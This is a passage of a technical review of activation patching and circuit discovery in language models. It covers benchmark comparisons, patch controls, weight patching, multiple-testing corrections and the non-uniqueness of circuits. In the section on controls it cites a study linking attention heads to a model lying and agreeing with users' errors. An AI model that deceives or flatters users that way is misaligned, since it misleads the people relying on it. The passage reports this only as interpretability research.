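where ∅ is the model with every component patched to its value on the corrupted input. They compute f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and plot it against size. One score is the area between this curve and 1, which is 0 if circuits of every size match the model. The other is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits with a strong preference for the right answer, even if it is stronger than the model's own.

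The table gives the first score, for which lower is better, on the John-and-Mary task and on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

| Method | John-and-Mary, GPT-2 small | John-and-Mary, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Real patches to each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
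| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mask learned over all connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across both scores and all tasks. Real patches did best on GPT-2 small but much worse than gradient estimates on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues note that limited compute meant they used fewer examples for the real patches, and that even the exact effect of each connection may poorly predict what happens when many change together. The learned mask selects connections jointly, but it didn't do best overall either.

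Neuron circuits did badly partly because of how the benchmark measures size. Including a neuron counts as including its share of every outgoing connection, so a neuron circuit reaches the size limit with few neurons. "Neuron" here means one coordinate of any activation, including a head's output. The result favours choosing individual connections when the goal is a small circuit, but it does not compare heads with MLP neurons.

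A follow-up competition improved some of these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on eight methods from three teams, none of which was best on every task and model. One team averaged the scores from several methods, and its best combination lowered the multiple-choice score on Qwen from 0.05 to 0.04. Another team resampled the examples and discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. This gave strong results on most tasks, but it scored 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B, worse than the 0.09 that plain edge attribution patching had reached.

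The third team scored complete paths from input to output instead of single connections, but this finer method did not reliably produce a better circuit. On the John-and-Mary task, it matched the best result in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.57 in Qwen, not far from random.

### Whole vectors, coordinates and learned features

The benchmark's other part compares finer and coarser patches within one activation. The experimenter picks a variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and tries to change it without changing anything else. The score is the percentage of patches that produce the predicted answer. The table shows the average score across layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

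| Variable and model | Whole vector | Sparse-autoencoder features | Selected coordinates | DAS directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma 2-2B | 61 (100) | 73 (90) | 84 (99) | 95 (97) |
| Position of right option, Gemma 2-2B | 44 (77) | 51 (65) | 63 (84) | 77 (93) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2-2B | 48 (62) | 64 (72) | 66 (71) | 75 (85) |
| Carried 1 in addition, Llama-3.1-8B | 35 (45) | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |

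At the best layer, patching the whole vector always transferred the answer letter, so a finer patch could not improve the result. The continent test is harder for a coarse patch because the patch should change the city's continent, which half the prompts ask about, without changing its country or language, which the other half ask about. A whole-vector patch tends to change all three.

Mueller and colleagues made the same comparison inside the S-inhibition heads. They first assigned whole heads to the position and name signals, which partly separated the two. The best assignment gave position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name to head 8.10. They then used DAS to find directions within the heads, and these separated the signals better. The mean squared error in predicting the logit difference fell from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name.

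Averaged over layers, sparse autoencoder features scored lower than the ordinary coordinates of the activation for all four variables in the table. Both methods used the same kind of learned mask to choose which features or coordinates to patch, so the comparison mainly tests the features themselves. Because it covers variables the experimenter already had in mind, it provides little evidence about whether autoencoders help discover new ones.

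DAS had an advantage because it learns its directions from the effects of patches. More flexible methods score even higher. In the competition, adding a nonlinear function during training raised the average for continents in Llama-3.1-8B from 75% to 84%. But Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods can be flexible enough to find a variable the model does not contain, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better account of the mechanism.

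### Which grain suits which question

Whole residual-stream patches are best for finding the layers and positions that hold the information, because they take little compute and include every component's contribution at the patched position. They cannot identify which component produced the information, and even a 100% success rate does not rule out several variables sharing the same vector.

For finding a compact circuit, the benchmark results support scoring connections with gradients and then testing the selected connections as a group. Patching every connection individually takes far more compute and did not reliably give a better circuit. A head's direct effect is more informative about what it contributes during normal processing than the effect of removing it, because the latter includes the model's compensation for the removal.

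Patching a direction rather than the whole vector is worth the extra work when one site appears to carry several variables and the experimenter has a test that should change only one of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend also reporting the result for the whole vector, which shows whether the finer patch was needed.

Patching a window of layers is useful for studying joint effects, as long as the experimenter also reports the window's width and the single-layer results. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if those effects are small. The same approach helps with a layer like R, where the whole layer matters but no single head does. A layer with 12 heads has only 66 pairs of heads, so patching every pair takes 66 forward passes.

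## From a patching effect to a claim about mechanism

At any grain, a patch measures only a change in the output. Suppose that restoring one head's output brings back the answer "Mary". To conclude that the head's job is to identify the right name, a researcher needs five further premises:

1. The patched network is in a state it could reach on ordinary text.
2. The effect comes from the content of the copied value, not from the disturbance of replacing it.
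3. The head computes the information and doesn't merely pass it on.
4. The head did not come out on top of a large search by chance.
5. No other circuit explains the behaviour equally well.

### States the network would not reach by itself

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching single neurons will eventually produce unnatural states. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. A donor at (1, 0) and a recipient at (0, 1) are both on its edge, but patching the first neuron gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes. In real networks, they found that difference-of-means patches, sparse autoencoders and DAS all produced states further from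 the natural ones than natural states were from each other. Copying a whole vector avoids mixing coordinates, but the copied vector is still combined with values from a different run at other positions.

Many of these departures are harmless. If the next matrix maps the unnatural part of an activation to zero, that part cannot affect the output. Other departures change how the network reaches its answer. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of its three hidden units is positive. They patch two class B inputs by adding the difference between the class means.

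| State | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Natural A inputs | (0.25, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Natural B inputs | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B input, patched | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches switch the answer to A, but the first does so only through the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input. Makelov and colleagues describe a similar case with dormant pathways.

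One proposed safeguard moves the patched state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states. The first patch then no longer switches the answer, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the switch. However, the safeguard also cancels the effect of the second patch, which produced exactly the hidden units of a natural A input. An average of natural states need not be natural itself, and here the safeguard moves both patched states to the midpoint between the two A states, where the network computes a sum of 0.

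Another remedy is to add a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. The penalty also requires a direction to train, so it cannot help with an ordinary patch of a head. For an ordinary patch, the experimenter can choose a donor close to the recipient, preferably by swapping a word rather than adding Gaussian noise, and repeat the patch in other contexts.

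### Content and disturbance

A patch can change the answer just by removing what was there before. Controls keep part of the disturbance and change the content:

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | Replace the value with its own stored copy | The patching code has an error |
| Random sites | Patch equally many other sites | Patching any sites would work |
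| Size-matched change | Shift the value equally far in a random direction | Any shift of this size would work |
| Unrelated donor | Copy the value from an unrelated example | Any natural value would work |

If the control has no effect and the real patch does, the experimenter can reject the explanation in the last column.

Random sites are a fair comparison only if they could affect the output about as much as the chosen sites. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) silences heads that it links both to lying and to agreeing with a user's errors. In Mistral-7B, this shifted the logit difference by 0.45. Silencing the same number of random heads shifted it by only 0.01, but silencing random heads with equally large output matrices shifted it by 0.31, so most of the effect was not specific to the chosen heads. In Gemma 2-2B, more of the effect was specific to the chosen heads, which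 produced a shift of 3.91 against 0.61 for the size-matched heads.

The size of a patch is also ambiguous when it covers several positions. If a patch shifts the activations at two positions by 3 and 4, the total shift is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A control with shifts of 0 and 5 has the same total but leaves one position untouched. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) therefore matches sizes in two ways, over all positions together and at each position separately.

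Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of neurons that passes the random-site control but fails the unrelated-donor control. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions also had almost no effect. These activations barely varied between questions, so the neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, but there was no sign that the signal concerned any particular city.

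A second experiment gave a mixed result. Yavuz asked three models questions that require two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through its main character, Simba, to the answer "Scar". Patching 12 neurons with their values from the question about the main character made the models prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba" in this case, in 28 of 32 problems. Patching random neurons never did this. Values from a different two-step question also typically removed 85% to 92% of the preference for the right answer, so much of the effect was disruption. The matching patch also raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1, which is better evidence that the patched values carry content.

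Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, show how an effect in the predicted direction can still have nothing to do with content. They studied nine mixture-of-experts models, in which a router scores several alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to the highest-scoring ones. The models judged whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. Let M be the log-probability of the verdict "incorrect" minus that of "correct", each averaged over its tokens. Du and colleagues swapped activations between a correct and an erroneous solution and calculated

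T = ½ (change in M for the correct solution − change in M for the erroneous solution)

A patch that only makes the model less certain can still produce a positive T, which appears to mean that each solution took on the other's verdict. Suppose M is −2 for the correct solution and 2 for the erroneous one, and such a patch moves these values to −1 and 1. Then T is ½ (1 − (−1)) = 1, although no information about correctness has passed between the solutions.

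Their remedy keeps one recipient and changes only the donor:

D = M with an erroneous donor − M with a correct donor

In the example, both donors would leave the recipient at the same value, so D would be 0. In the experiment, replacing the router scores in every layer gave a positive T in all nine models, larger than random changes of the same size gave, but D was reliably positive in only one. The test could detect a dependence on correctness in other components. With patches at one layer and the last token, D was reliably positive for the residual stream in eight models, for the experts' output in five and for the router scores in none. Yet a probe could read correctness from the router scores, ranking a correct step above an erroneous one 80% to 88% of the time, depending on the model.

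Even D does not isolate correctness, because erroneous steps may also differ from correct ones in wording. Du and colleagues compared donors with the same correctness but different wording. In one model, OLMoE, the difference in wording reproduced about two-thirds of the residual-stream effect.

A single unrelated donor may also be atypical. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) draws 50 donors from other items. In every model, the matching donor restored more than any of these 50. If the matching donor were no different from the rest, it would have a 1 in 51 chance of ranking first in a given model.

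An effect that survives when a control donor replaces the real one can support or undermine a claim about mechanism, depending on what the two donors share. Wessel required the matching donor to produce a larger effect than a donor with the same rule but different words. The induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B fail this requirement only because they carry the rule, which both donors share. A donor with a different rule would test whether the rule matters.

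### Carrying information and computing it

An activation includes the results of everything upstream, so patching it cannot show where the model computed them. Suppose fine-tuning trains component A to detect an instruction, while component B, which passes A's output on, stays the same. Copying either component's activation from the fine-tuned model into the original reproduces the fine-tuned behaviour. Copying A's weights also reproduces it, but copying B's weights has no effect because they are the same in both models.

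Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, apply this idea to models before and after instruction tuning. Both models receive the same input, and the patch gives one head or MLP neuron in the original model its fine-tuned weights. The measure F is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at a chosen layer and a direction associated with following the instruction:

effect = (F patched − F original) / (F fine-tuned − F original)

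On a task that required answers in capital letters, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B mainly selected heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly selected neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the selected heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons that weight patching selected recovered more. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons create the signal and middle heads collect and route it.

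They also traced the 20 highest-ranked heads back to the neurons that feed them. Each head's neurons overlapped with those from weight patching by 35% on average. Some overlap is expected because both rankings give more weight to neurons that fine-tuning changed more.

Weight patching needs two versions of a model and finds only what differs between them, so it misses any part of the mechanism that the original model already had. If fine-tuning changed both A and B and the behaviour needs both changes, patching either one alone does nothing. The method copies all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, because heads may share keys and values. This may make heads look less important as sources.

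Patching the neurons one by one is also slow, taking about 25 hours in the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days in Llama-2-13B. A gradient estimate took under 30 seconds in either model, but only 80% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from real weight patches in the smaller model, and 49% in the larger.

Editing a fact might offer an independent test of where a model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared patching with editing on 652 facts in GPT-J. They measured how much restoring the MLP outputs around each layer recovered the right answer. They then made the model give a chosen false answer using ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one MLP's second matrix.

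At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful on facts with a larger patching effect at that layer (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching effects raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. The 94.7% may therefore mostly reflect failures at the last layer. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and patching effects never added more than 3.2 percentage points. A ceiling on success does not explain why patching effects added so little in these experiments.

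Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing finds where the model carries a fact during a forward pass, while an edit at another layer can override that information. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. If they are right, whether an edit succeeds where patching predicts neither confirms nor refutes the patching result.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthen the second point. They searched for the best possible edit at each site and found a case in which edits at random sites worked as well as training the whole model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared layers, but a finer choice of site may still help limit side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editors guided by causal tracing often disturb similar but unrelated facts. It selects individual neurons instead, which improves the edits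 but reduces fluency somewhat. This is a practical reason to choose sites carefully, but not evidence that the selected neurons originally stored the fact.

### One site chosen from thousands

A scan of thousands of sites, like the one of WaLa, can also turn up effects by chance. Suppose a scan tests 5,000 cells, none of which has any effect on average. With a threshold of 1%, each inert cell has a 1% chance of passing, so the expected number of false discoveries is

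5,000 × 0.01 = 50

If the tests are independent, the number will usually fall between 36 and 64. The network's response to a patch varies between prompts, even if the network is deterministic, so an inert cell can have a positive average effect in a particular sample.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here, each cell would need a p-value of at most 0.01 / 5,000 = 0.000002, which keeps the chance of any false discovery to 1% or less. This threshold is so strict that it can miss many real effects.

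The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the cells that pass. For a limit of 5%, the experimenter sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 k / 5,000. The cells with the k smallest p-values pass. If k is 100, the cutoff is 0.001. At that cutoff, 5,000 inert cells would produce about five false discoveries, or 5% of the 100. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive correlation, but neighbouring cells in a network can be related in more complicated ways. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) uses this correction when comparing activations across a model's layers.

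Correction does not remove the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest of many measurements. To get an unbiased estimate of the effect at the chosen site, the experimenter needs to measure it again on an independent set of sentence pairs. The second set also reduces false positives. If 50 inert cells pass on the first set, a test at 1% on the second will pass only 0.5 of them on average. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* splits its data this way 200 times, so its result does not depend on one lucky split.

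The new pairs must be independent of the pairs used to select the heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which studies how misleading cues change a model's answers, selects heads on one set of cases and tests them on another. In four of its models, however, a test case can contain the same question as a selection case with a different type of cue. A head that responds to the question could then pass both selection and testing. Du and colleagues grouped related pairs when they estimated uncertainty, which gave 235 independent groups from 290 pairs.

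*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs because the study did not correct for multiple tests. The paper repeats the mistake with a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Correlating the model's activations with the sentiment of 300 film reviews still produces many apparently significant results.

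A correction would remove those results, but the paper also recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network, since some methods find large effects there too. For ordinary patching, this control is often too easy to pass. A randomised GPT-2 has no preference for "Mary", so a restoring patch has little to restore. The control is more useful for methods that learn from the data, such as DAS, because a flexible search may find a direction that produces the desired output even in a network that never learned the task.

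### Several circuits for one behaviour

A real and repeatable effect may still fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

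They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. This gave 159 perfect matches, at least one for each algorithm. Larger networks had more possible explanations, and training on several tasks at once reduced the number. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

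Some of the 85 subnetworks may just be others with extra connections that do nothing, in which case the count overstates how many are meaningfully different. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still did not narrow the candidates to one.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in language models, looking for alternative sets that could switch the answer. In 17 of the 28 problems where patching the whole group switched the answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each switch it alone. This does not require two separate mechanisms. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. Any four neurons then switch the answer, so the group can be divided into three sets that each switch it. Yavuz's measured effects were roughly additive, and non-overlapping sets were more common when the right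 answer's initial lead was small, as this explanation predicts.

Different circuits can also be samples of one redundant mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, using words of different frequencies and repeating each search three times. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found with rare words generally worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency groups retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

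Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a less reassuring result by varying the method of analysis. Mahale searched for the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, and 7,561 of them produced one. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Mahale then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mainly used, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

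Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the layers of equal-sized circuits, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits found by the searches therefore agree more often than chance would predict, but not often enough to establish where the behaviour takes place.

The circuits were not interchangeable either, since their agreement in behaviour was barely above chance. However, about a third of them had only ten of 32,491 possible connections. Circuits that small probably cannot perform the task, so their disagreement is weak evidence about whether good circuits differ. The two studies are also compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale mainly changed the method.

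Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a model, several explanations may serve equally well, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and then adding interventions for which they predict different results. Wang and colleagues used such interventions on the S-inhibition heads, with donor sentences that changed the repeated name and its position separately.
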